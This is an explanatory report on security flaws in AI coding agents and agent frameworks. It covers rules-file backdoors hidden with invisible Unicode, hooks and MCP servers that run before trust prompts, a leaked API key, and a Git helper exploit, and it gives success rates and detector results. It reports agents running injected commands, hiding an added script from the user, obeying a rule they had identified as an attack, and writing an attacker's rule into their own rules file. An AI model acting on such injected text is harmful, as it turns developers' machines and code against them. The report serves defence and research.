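# Security flaws in agent frameworks and AI coding assistants, including backdoors in rules files and editor settings

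## What does a coding agent read and run when it opens a project?

A coding agent is an AI assistant that works from a code editor or terminal and can read and edit a software project's files and run commands in it. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Older coding assistants completed lines and wrote comments, while a coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a bug, and works through the steps on its own. Developers build agents with agent frameworks, which are software libraries and platforms that supply the memory, the tools and the code that connects them.

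Coding agents take some of their instructions and settings from whatever project is open, and they act with the permissions of the person who opened it. Developers often open other people's projects. A file in such a project can steer the model towards a harmful command, or it can make the agent program or the editor start a harmful program without involving the model. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists disclosed flaws like these in all four products named above. Attackers have also used such methods. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious JavaScript packages that planted start-up commands in Claude Code projects.

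### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it all back. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests, which might lead the agent to run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same kind of loop in Codex.

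A coding agent's context window (the text that the model can take into account at one time) holds the user's request, the vendor's instructions, the rules files (text files of standing instructions for the agent) and the result of each tool call. Liu and colleagues point out that the model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, or word fragments, with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in material the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's words are added to the user's input or the system prompt, from indirect injection, where they are in a web page or document that the model consults. A successful injection can make a coding agent issue a command, whereas in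 a chatbot it produces bad text that a person can discard.

Before executing a tool call, the harness can show a prompt asking the developer to approve that particular action. In Manual mode, Claude Code requires approval before it edits files or runs most commands. It runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without approval. When prompted about a command that runs the tests, for example, the developer can approve it once, approve all commands of that form from then on, switch to a more automatic mode, or refuse. In an auto-approve mode, the agent acts without asking each time. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Developers therefore see fewer approval prompts than older accounts of these attacks suggest.

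The harness enforces permission rules independently of the model, as Anthropic stresses in its documentation. A sentence in a rules file can change what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows, unless the model manages to edit the harness's settings.

### From the opening of a folder to the first answer

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar repository (a project folder and its history in the version-control system Git) and starts a coding agent in it.

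The user usually first sees a prompt to confirm that they trust the folder's contents. OpenAI's *Config basics* explains that Codex skips the settings and hooks in a project's configuration folder if the user has not trusted the project. Claude Code also does not run hooks until the user confirms trust.

After the user says yes, the harness applies the project settings, which are stored inside the project and change how the agent behaves for anyone who opens it. The main settings file is `.claude/settings.json` in Claude Code and `.codex/config.toml` in Codex. These files can grant permissions, set environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) and define hooks. Anthropic advises teams to commit the Claude Code file to the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. An attacker can use the same mechanism by publishing a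 repository that contains malicious settings.

Programs then start running. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. Anthropic warns that hook commands run with the user's full permissions. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, and a local one runs as a process on the developer's own machine. Codex immediately starts the local servers that a trusted project defines, even if the model never calls them, while Claude Code asks for separate trust in new servers. The harness also runs Git to give the model the current branch, the uncommitted changes and the recent commits. Git can run its own hooks from the project folder, and project settings can influence where the operating system looks for the Git program. If the agent works inside an editor, the editor also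 reads its own settings and may run tasks that the project's author set to start when the project opens.

Datadog Security Labs tested Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185. In both, code from the repository ran after the developer opened the project and accepted the trust prompt. The developer didn't have to type anything else or approve a command, and the code ran without a reply from the model.

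The harness also assembles the first prompt. It starts with the vendor's system prompt, which the user never sees. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what follows in Claude Code: the project's rules file (CLAUDE.md, or an AGENTS.md in its place), notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, the names of the tools that MCP servers offer, and a description of each skill. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, and its full text enters the prompt only when the agent uses it. A plugin bundles several parts, such as skills, hooks and MCP servers. Users may not notice any of this. Lee and colleagues found that all eight coding agents they examined kept rules files inside the project folder, and that seven added the contents to the prompt without notifying the user.

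The developer types a request only at this point. The model then requests files, and each one adds more text to the prompt from whoever wrote the project. Rules that apply only to certain files are added along with the first matching file. Hooks may run again after every edit. The developer gets the first answer once the model has no more tool calls to make.

### Text that a model may obey and settings that a program runs

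A rules file works only if the model follows it, and this is true of honest rules too. Anthropic's *Explore the .claude directory* advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files may reduce adherence. The attack known as the Rules File Backdoor relies on hostile rules. Liu and colleagues tested how often assistants follow such rules by putting poisoned rules files into five real codebases, giving Cursor and GitHub Copilot an ordinary coding task, and recording the commands they executed. Across 314 attack texts, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%.

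Those were product versions from mid-2025, running models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vendors train their models against such attacks, so the figures do not show today's success rate. Some attempts probably still succeed while others fail. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* credits training with reducing the risk but holds that no model will ever resist prompt injection completely. An attack through the model also has an advantage over ordinary malware because the model can improvise. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the injected text asked for cloud credentials, and the attacker did not have to know where they were. The assistant first scanned the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the first approach was inefficient.

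An ordinary program parses a hook or an MCP server definition and does what it specifies every time, whatever model is in use, so an attacker doesn't need to persuade the model. The worst result is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program with the victim's permissions. The attack works only if the program accepts the setting, and vendors can change the program to reject it. Claude Code used to let a project's settings file turn off all permission prompts, but since version 2.1.257 it ignores that value when it comes from a project. This kind of change can block a route of attack completely, which nobody can guarantee for a change to the model.

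Many of the flaws in this field have a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known security flaws. CVE-2025-65099, for instance, is a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious configuration file run code before the developer saw the trust prompt.

Some attacks combine the two mechanisms. Liu and colleagues describe one against GitHub Copilot in which text hidden in source files could lead the model to edit the project's editor settings and turn on automatic approval of terminal commands. The injection can fail, but once the setting is in place, the editor applies it mechanically and later commands run without an approval prompt. Skills mix text and execution differently. A skill file in Claude Code can contain a command that the harness runs before the model reads the skill, to insert the command's output into the text.

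In the table below, "committers" are all those whose changes end up in the copy of the repository that the victim opens.

| File type | Who can change it | What consumes it | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules files (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, `.cursor/rules`) | Committers; authors of shared rules and templates | The model, usually from the start of the session | The model writes harmful code or runs harmful commands |
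| Source files, READMEs, file names | Committers; authors of included packages | The model, when it reads or lists them | The same |
| Skills | Committers; skill publishers | The model, and the harness for embedded commands | Arbitrary code execution |
| Agent settings (`.claude/settings.json`, `.codex/config.toml`) | Committers; a misled model with write access | The harness | Fewer approval prompts; arbitrary code execution through environment variables |
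| Agent hooks | Committers; plugin publishers | The harness, at set events | Arbitrary code execution without the model |
| MCP server definitions (`.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml`) | Committers; plugin publishers | The harness, which starts the server; the model, which reads the tool descriptions | Arbitrary code execution at start-up; prompt injection |
| Plugins | Plugin publishers; committers can enable them for a project | The harness and the model | Arbitrary code execution |
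| Editor settings and tasks (`.vscode`) | Committers; a misled model with write access | The editor | Arbitrary code execution on opening; approvals switched off |
| Git's own hooks and configuration (`.git`) | Whoever supplies the folder with its `.git` directory, for example as an archive; an ordinary clone does not copy them | Git, when the harness or the user runs it | Arbitrary code execution |

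### Where the attacker starts

The usual attacker controls something that the developer will open, and wants to take data from the developer's machine or run commands on it. The attacker cannot log in to that machine or answer its prompts. Lee and colleagues describe two versions of this attacker. One can reach files inside the project folder but none outside it. The other has no access to the machine and waits for the user or the agent to fetch malicious material, for example from a web page.

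They concede that a wholly malicious folder is a strong assumption, since such a folder could harm a developer without any AI. That objection is fair, because anyone who runs a stranger's build script takes a similar risk. But many developers open a project to find out whether it is safe to run, and opening it with a coding agent can itself run code.

An attacker can get a file in front of a victim in several ways. One is to publish a repository and give people a reason to open it. Datadog Security Labs mentions take-home job interviews, open-source projects that need debugging and sample applications from new vendors. Someone without write access to a repository can still submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and a reviewer who switches to the pull request's branch to test it gives the agent the attacker's version of the files. Templates, rules files and skills spread when people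 copy them. Liu and colleagues note that publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub, with no security review.

An attacker who controls only one package in an otherwise legitimate project is in a weaker position. The model may read the package's files, but the project's own settings are stored elsewhere, so the package must write to them to change them, as the three JavaScript packages did. Timing can offset much of this disadvantage. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI extend trust in a folder to later changes, although Codex asks again about changed hooks. A repository that a developer trusted months ago can therefore be a better target than a new one.

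## How can a rules file make an assistant write or run harmful code?

Developers copy rules files from strangers, seldom read them closely and leave them in a project for months. An attacker who gets a few lines into such a file can try to make the agent run a harmful command immediately on the developer's machine or write harmful code into the project. That code then runs wherever people use the finished software.

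### The Rules File Backdoor

The Rules File Backdoor, an attack that the security company Pillar Security published in March 2025, makes the agent write harmful code. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) shows the attack step by step in Cursor.

The researchers wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages, but hid further instructions in it using invisible Unicode characters. They then asked Cursor's agent to create a simple HTML page. The agent created the page and added a script tag that makes a visitor's browser fetch and run code from another site, which the attacker controls. Its reply to the developer did not mention the script.

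Invisible encoding kept human readers from seeing the text that ordered the model to add the script. The hidden text included a short story that presented the script as a security requirement, to get around the model's training against harmful requests. It also instructed the model not to mention the change in its replies, so the chat history held no trace of it.

The attack hides why the assistant added the script, but the script itself was in plain view in the finished page, and a developer who read the code would have found it. One extra line is much easier to miss when an agent has changed forty files than in a ten-line page. Karliner also lists subtler flaws that a poisoned rule could introduce, such as weak encryption, a login check that can be bypassed, or "debugging" code that sends out passwords, all of which would look like ordinary careless programming. Pillar demonstrated only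 the script, once in Cursor and once in GitHub Copilot, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

### Why a reviewer sees nothing

Computers store text as numbers, one for each character, and a font supplies the shapes people see. The Unicode standard, which assigns the numbers, includes a disused block called Tags. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes it as a second copy of the printable ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and punctuation) in a range that virtually no font displays. Anyone can write an English sentence in tag characters, and a reader sees only the visible words around it. A language model receives the numbers, cut into tokens, rather than the displayed text. Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read tag characters as ordinary text.

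Review tools also show people the rendered text. Karliner found that the characters were invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests, including those to public collections of shared rules. Right after the title of a linked page, the article's own reference list contains about sixty invisible tag characters that spell out a request to AI readers for emoji and a joke about getting hacked. Somebody may have copied them along with the title, because invisible characters survive copying and pasting.

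Reviewers can also miss malicious characters that are visible. daniel.haxx.se's *Detecting malicious Unicode* describes how James Fuller, a contributor to the data-transfer program curl, replaced one letter in a web address with a Unicode letter that looks identical. He did it to teach the project a lesson, and no reviewer or automated check flagged the change. A rules file could use the same kind of substitution to send an agent to a look-alike address.

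A model that can read hidden text may not obey it. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models 30 trivia questions, each with a hidden instruction to answer something else. Graves hid the instructions using either tag characters or zero-width characters, which take up no space and each stand for one of a letter's eight binary digits. Without tools or any hint about the hidden text, no model followed it more than 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running Python code but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. When the model had the tool and the system prompt explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. In those cases, the models wrote a small program to do the decoding.

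How well each encoding worked depended on the model. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions encoded in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 almost never did, but it followed those encoded in zero-width characters about 70% of the time. An attacker might include both encodings.

A coding agent always has tools, so Graves's results without tools matter less here than the effect of the hint. Someone who controls a rules file could add visible decoding instructions, but a reviewer might notice them, which would undo much of the advantage of hiding the text. Pillar's demonstration worked without a visible hint on the products of early 2025. Graves's low figures suggest that invisible text alone is now a rather unreliable way to steer a model, although the test used one-word answers to trivia questions and no coding agent.

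### Finding hidden characters by counting bytes

A file's size gives hidden text away. Suppose a rules file displays 120 characters, all of them ASCII. In UTF-8, the usual format for storing Unicode text, an ASCII character takes one byte and a tag character takes four. If somebody has added 500 tag characters, the size is

120 × 1 + 500 × 4 = 2,120 bytes.

The reviewer sees two short lines, which should take up 120 bytes, but has 2,000 bytes to account for. That is enough for 80 or 90 hidden English words. The zero-width code would be even more conspicuous. It needs eight three-byte characters for every hidden letter, so the same message would take 12,000 bytes.

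Size is only a first check, because ordinary text also contains characters longer than one byte. Accented letters take two, most Chinese characters three and most emoji four. Searching for the specific invisible characters works better, but a scanner still has to allow for legitimate uses. Some flag emoji contain tag characters, and Persian spelling needs a zero-width character. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, decoded all the invisible Unicode in the README files of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub. They found some in 1,777 files, nearly all of it harmless. One file contained an instruction asking agents to praise a certain contributor. A long run of tag characters in an English rules file is therefore a strong warning sign, while a single zero-width character is only weak evidence of an attack.

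The same census suggests that a scanner for invisible Unicode would miss most of the text that people hide from human readers and address to AI. Of the 107 repositories with such text in their README, 105 used HTML comments, which are plain ASCII. GitHub omits these comments from the formatted page, but an agent that receives the raw file sees them. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are also Markdown files, so reviewers should read the raw text rather than the formatted page. Nakibly and Babo did not count rules files, so the share that contain hidden instructions is unknown, but attackers have planted an AGENTS.md file in at least one real incident.

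### Forks, templates and the vendors' answers

A poisoned rules file keeps working as long as it stays in the repository, and it affects everyone on the team who uses an agent there. It also spreads to every fork, which is someone's own copy of a repository on GitHub, because a fork contains all the files of the original. If the file is in a project template, every project that starts from the template gets it too. Karliner adds that poisoned rules can also spread through forums where developers recommend rules to each other and through pull requests that slip a poisoned file into a popular project. If the maintainers of the original later delete the file, it remains in existing forks, and the code that agents wrote under its influence remains too.

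Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility. Pillar then sent a fuller demonstration, and on 8 March Cursor repeated that its product had no vulnerability. GitHub learned of the attack on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

The vendors are partly right that users are responsible for the rules files they choose, since an agent is supposed to obey those files and no program can tell for certain which rules the user would disown. But users cannot review text that the screen does not show. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. GitHub (2025) says that AI in particular may interpret such a file differently from how it looks. It credits Pillar's work and recommends opening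 the file in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, which highlights the characters by default. An older notice, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*, covered only characters that reverse the direction of text and so make code appear in a different order from the one the computer uses.

The newer warning helps people who view the file on GitHub's website. Developers who download a repository from the terminal or copy a rule from another site never see it, and it does not change what an agent reads. It also does not cover look-alike letters, according to a reply to a reader on daniel.haxx.se two weeks later.

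### How often agents run commands from a rules file

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often a rules file could make an assistant run harmful commands, rather than write harmful code. Success rates in their test system, AIShellJack, ranged from 41% to 84%. The attack texts covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they are inside a computer system. The researchers took the commands from an open-source library that companies use to test their security software. They rewrote the descriptions in neutral technical language, removing words like "adversary" and "steal", and inserted them one at a time, as visible text, into a real rules file from a popular public collection. They then asked the agent to refactor the codebase, which means to reorganise the code without changing what it does. Most of the attack texts described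 an aim, such as creating a new user account, and left the agent to work out the command.

In Cursor's Auto mode, where Cursor chooses the model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five codebases was open. On one of them, written in TypeScript, Liu and colleagues compared editors and models:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
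| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The editor made more difference than the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the more compliant of the two named models in Cursor but the less compliant in Copilot, where it carried out only ordinary development commands in 44.9% of runs.

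Success also depended on the attacker's objective. The next table gives averages over the five codebases for Cursor in Auto mode. Some attack texts count towards more than one objective.

| Objective | Attack texts | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into a system | 3 | 93.3% |
| Exploring the machine | 56 | 91.1% |
| Damaging or disrupting it | 20 | 83.0% |
| Contacting the attacker's server | 17 | 80.0% |
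| Gathering data | 20 | 77.0% |
| Running the attacker's programs | 30 | 75.3% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 38 | 71.5% |
| Finding passwords and keys | 39 | 68.2% |
| Evading security tools | 113 | 67.6% |
| Staying on the machine | 37 | 62.7% |
| Sending data out | 9 | 55.6% |

Exploring a machine probably succeeded so often because it takes commands that developers use all day, such as listing folders. Sending data out, the most obviously harmful step, succeeded least often, although nine attack texts are too few for a firm figure.

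The researchers also varied the developer's request and the passage inserted into the rules file, running 20 attacks for each version. Changing the request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded whether or not the request mentioned the rules, and even when the developer only wanted a README rewritten. The framing of the inserted passage had a much larger effect. When it presented the command as a compulsory part of the job, at least 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded, while two versions without this framing succeeded zero times and once. Someone reviewing a rules file can therefore look for commands that must run before any other work, since legitimate coding conventions rarely include them.

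### What the auto-approve setting does to these figures

Liu and colleagues turned off every approval prompt. Cursor ran in an auto-approve mode with no restrictions on commands, and Copilot approved everything with an empty list of forbidden commands. The rates show how often an attack succeeds when nobody checks. Fewer attacks would succeed against a developer who reads each approval prompt and refuses strange commands, but the study did not measure how many fewer. The setting was realistic in 2025 for developers who let the agent run unattended, which the researchers describe as common practice. It differs from the classifier-reviewed mode that is now Claude Code's default.

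The definition of success was also generous, since an attack counted if the agent ran a command that partly matched the expected one, even if the attack did not finish. The researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They agreed with the automatic verdict in 99.1% of cases and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. If that share holds across all the results, the success rates for complete attacks range from roughly 37% to 75%.

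Approval prompts offer limited protection, because a rules file can have the agent write a harmful command into the project's code instead of running it directly. In a further test, Liu and colleagues had the rules file ask the agent to put the command in the project's main program, and the resulting code contained it in 277 of 314 cases. The command runs when the developer starts the program, which is a normal thing to approve. The approval prompt would show only a request to run the project's own program, so a developer who hadn't read the code wouldn't know about the harmful command.

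### Replacing a package with the attacker's copy

A poisoned rule that looks like something an honest company might write doesn't need invisible characters or a strange command. Many companies, for example, tell their developers to use an in-house version of a public package. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoned rules that imitate this instruction. The attacker publishes a package that works like a well-known one but also does something harmful, and the rule makes the agent import it in place of the real one. The term "package hallucination" comes from research on models that invent package names by accident, but here the attacker chooses the package name.

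The researchers made ten such packages. Each worked as a substitute for a real Python package but also printed a message when it ran. To avoid harming real users, they put the packages on a private copy of Python's public package index, where the agents could install them. The tests covered three benchmarks, eight agent frameworks and coding agents, and 13 language models. As in AIShellJack, all the agents ran without manual confirmation.

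The researchers optimised the wording of the inserted passage. A language model repeatedly rewrote it, and a program kept the versions that worked best on an agent the researchers ran themselves. An attacker can do this without access to the victim's agent. In the setup the paper describes in detail, the passage made up about 1% of the text the model received.

In the main experiment, the agent used the framework OpenHands with one of five openly available models, and had to write programs that would normally import one of five popular packages. On average, it imported the attacker's package in 79.29% of the tasks where it would otherwise have imported the real one. Among tasks where the agent's code also ran properly without an attack, the attacker's package ran in 67.68%. Wang and colleagues describe the first figure as more than five times that of an earlier hand-written injection, which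 reached 14.99%. That is a weak baseline, because an older automatic method called TAP averages about 45% over the same combinations of package and model. The new attack's rate is less than twice TAP's.

A wording optimised on one agent usually worked on others. The researchers developed it on OpenHands with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B and then tried it elsewhere:

- With GPT-5.5 in the same framework, it led to the import of the false package in 97.92% of tasks for pandas, a package for data tables, but only 38.55% for the numerical package numpy.
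- With the same model in five other agent frameworks, the average was 71.55%.
- In Cursor, where both the framework and the model were different, the rate was between 69% and 98%, depending on the package and the model setting.
- In Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was between 31% and 59%, the lowest range among the commercial products.

More widely used packages were harder to replace. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen more correct uses of them in training. They also found that, within the same framework, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which they attribute to those models following rules more faithfully. This suggests that general progress in models may not solve the problem, though a correlation across a dozen models does not establish the cause.

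The high averages come from short programs that the agent wrote from scratch. On 43 tasks that required changes to several files in an existing project, the rate fell to 18.6%. The researchers think that the surrounding code weakens the effect of the inserted passage. The existing files also already import the real package, which gives the model a pattern to follow. Much professional work is closer to these tasks, so 18.6% may be the more useful number for an established codebase and 79% for a new one.

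The researchers read the records of all 87 numpy tasks given to Claude Code. The attack succeeded in 27 of them. In these the agent usually cited the rule as a legitimate policy, but in three cases its reasoning identified the rule as an attack and it complied anyway. In 16 tasks the agent became suspicious and refused, often with a warning to the user, and in 11 it used the real package without comment. In the remaining 33, more than half of the failed attacks, the agent first imported the false package, found that it was not installed and went back to the real one. The agent therefore followed the rule at first in 60 of the 87 tasks, or 69%. The failed import stopped more attacks than the model's judgement did, but it would not have protected a user whose machine already had the false package installed. The false names also ended in a conspicuous suffix, and the agent explained some of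 its refusals by saying that no such package exists. A more believable name might have aroused less suspicion.

### Whether detectors can recognise a poisoned file

Wang and colleagues gave five prompt-injection detectors 100 ordinary rules files and the same 100 files with an optimised passage inserted at the beginning.

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
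| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |

Detectors of this kind look for instructions to a model in material that should contain none, such as an email or a web page, but a rules file consists entirely of such instructions. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to judge the text, caught the most attacks but also flagged a third of the harmless files. PIShield did better overall, but its 11% false-alarm rate is high if nearly every file it checks is harmless. The attack passages were optimised only against agents, so an attacker who also tested against the detectors could presumably evade them more often.

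The developer could probably have caught this attack with a simpler check, comparing the packages that the new code imports with a list of approved ones. This check works however persuasive the rule is, because the false package has to be named openly in the agent's output. It would not catch a rule that asks for weak encryption or a faulty login check.

### Results for newer models

Since the AIShellJack tests, models have become much better at ignoring instructions from strangers. On two older benchmarks for prompt injection, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeed no more than 1% of the time. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks they had found hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests, using simulated tools and five models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Four of the five never did what the attacker wanted. The fifth, the small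 and fast GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in eight cases. However, Opus returned no answer at all in 22 of its 43 runs, which left the legitimate task undone too.

Malicious instructions are harder to resist in a rules file than in an issue written by a stranger. A model can learn to treat the issue as material to work on and give no authority to commands inside it, but it can't learn to ignore rules files, because users write them to be obeyed. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tests attacks on agents that keep instructions and memories between sessions, including attacks in which a poisoned rules file was already in place when the user gave the agent an ordinary task. In these tests, Codex with GPT-5.4, a model that resists nearly everything in the older benchmarks, carried out the attacker's action in 19 of 30 cases (63.3%), compared with 7 of 30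 when the instructions were in an email, file or web page that the agent came across during the task.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 followed the poisoned rules file in only 4 of 30 cases, and the other injections in 5 of 30. The low rate may partly reflect a general tendency not to act, because it completed the user's own task in only 11 of 30 cases, compared with 23 for Codex. The harness also seems to matter. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can also run commands, Sonnet 4.5 followed the poisoned rules file in 86.7% of cases.

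These percentages are probably higher than an average attacker would achieve, because Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded in a trial run on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of the tasks were office work, such as filing expenses or updating contacts, and thirty cases per agent leave a wide margin of error. Still, the difference between the rules file and the other sources in Codex is large enough to take seriously. It is also consistent with the average over five other agents, where AGENTS.md was the most effective of five places to plant an instruction.

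Li and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could get the agent to poison its own rules file. The user's task led the agent to a web page or document that contained a new "rule", and the attack succeeded if the agent saved it. Codex wrote the rule into AGENTS.md in 23 of 30 cases, and Claude Code wrote it into CLAUDE.md in 13 of 30. An attacker can therefore sometimes poison a rules file without a pull request or a shared template, even if the developer wrote the file personally.

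Better resistance to prompt injection has made attacks through strangers' text much less reliable, but it has helped less against attacks through rules files. In the 2026 tests, rules-file attacks on commercial coding agents still succeeded between 13% and 98% of the time, depending on the agent, the model and the requested action. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both teams tested either without manual approval or with attacks chosen because they work. Opus 5.5 and other models from the same period have shown their resistance only against hidden text in issues and pull requests, which there is good reason to treat as untrusted.

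## How can a project run commands before the user has agreed to anything?

Vendors intend the trust prompt to come before anything in a project can take effect. By the time it appears, however, a coding agent has usually read some of the project's files and may have started other programs to learn about the folder, all without involving the model. If the project can choose a command for any of this early work, the command runs before the user answers the prompt, and refusing trust comes too late to prevent it.

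Most of the documented cases concern Claude Code, probably in part because researchers have examined it most. Codex, Cursor and several smaller agents have had the same kind of flaw.

### MCP servers that a project approved for itself

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they found in Claude Code for the security company Check Point. They first tested a hook that opened the calculator, a common harmless stand-in for malware. The hook ran as soon as they accepted the trust prompt, although the prompt's wording had led them to expect a second question before any command ran. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which mentioned that commands in `.mcp.json`, the file where a project defines its MCP servers, might run. Users were now more likely to refuse, so the researchers looked for a way to run a command without any answer from the user.

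Claude Code had two options for approving MCP servers automatically. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approved every server that the project defined, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approved those on a list. They let a team share tools without each member approving them. But Claude Code also accepted these options from `.claude/settings.json`, which is in the same repository as the server definitions, so whoever wrote the project could both define a server and approve it. When the researchers started Claude Code in such a project, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust prompt. They then replaced the calculator with a command that gave them remote control of the machine.

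This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Cloning the repository (copying it with Git) also copied both files, so the victim only had to clone it and start Claude Code in it. Since Anthropic's fix, no MCP server starts before the user approves it, whatever the project settings contain.

Codex had a similar weakness. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), versions up to 0.23.0 loaded a project's `.codex/config.toml` and its environment variable file without asking the user, and immediately ran the commands in the MCP definitions.

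### A redirected address that leaked the API key

Claude Code's project settings can also set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which determines which server Claude Code sends its requests to. Donenfeld and Vanunu first changed it to route the traffic through a program on their own machine so they could read it. They saw several requests go out before they had answered the trust prompt. The requests contained file names and recent commit messages, and each one included the full API key, the secret that identifies a customer's account to Anthropic.

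CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker put the address of their own server in a project's settings and receive the key as soon as a victim started Claude Code there. The attack runs no command on the victim's machine, so a tool that watches for suspicious commands would not detect it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it sends any request. According to the researchers, projects can still set the server address.

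Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a thief with a stolen API key could access colleagues' files as well as run queries at the victim's expense. Anthropic's developer platform groups API keys into workspaces, and files belong to the whole workspace, so each key can reach files that other developers uploaded with their own keys. The platform let users download only files that Claude had produced with its code execution tool, not uploaded files. The researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool. They then downloaded the copy, which was identical to the original.

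An attacker with the key could read every file in the workspace, delete files, add misleading ones or fill the 100 GB storage quota. The researchers showed this in their own workspace with two keys. The damage to a real team would depend on what it kept there, and many teams may have stored nothing sensitive.

The dates for all three flaws are as follows:

| Flaw in Claude Code | Reported | Fixed | Advisory or CVE published |
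|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks that ran after an unclear trust prompt | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| Self-approved MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Redirected service address (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026, after all the flaws had been fixed. Anthropic received the second report eight days after the final fix for the first. The API key leak took the longest to fix, at two months.

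### The Git setting that names a program

A project can also run a command through Git, without using the agent's own settings. Checking every file in a large project for changes is slow, so Git has a setting, `core.fsmonitor`, that names a helper program to report which files have changed. Git starts the helper whenever it refreshes its index, its record of the project's files. Both `git status` and `git diff` refresh the index.

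Git reads this setting from both the user's own configuration and `.git/config` inside the project folder, so whoever prepares the folder can name any command as the helper. When a coding agent checks the project in the background with `git status` or a similar command, Git runs the attacker's command.

The agent's own call looks harmless because the malicious part is in a configuration file. In Codex, a helper runs with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox that restricts Codex's commands and without an approval prompt, according to OpenAI's description of the flaw, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*.

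A clone does not carry the setting, because Git creates a new `.git/config` instead of copying the original. The folder has to arrive with its `.git` directory intact, such as in a zip archive, on a USB stick or through a shared drive. This makes the attack considerably narrower than the attacks Check Point reported, which worked through a clone. It is still realistic because, as paddo (2026) points out in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, developers receive whole folders from clients and colleagues.

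### The same flaw in editors, 2021 and 2022

Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Microsoft fixed it in Visual Studio Code 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains fixed it in version 2021.3.1 of its editors (CVE-2022-24346). In March 2022, the researcher Justin Steven published a detailed account of the technique and listed other software that ran Git when opening a folder, including command-line prompts that display the current branch.

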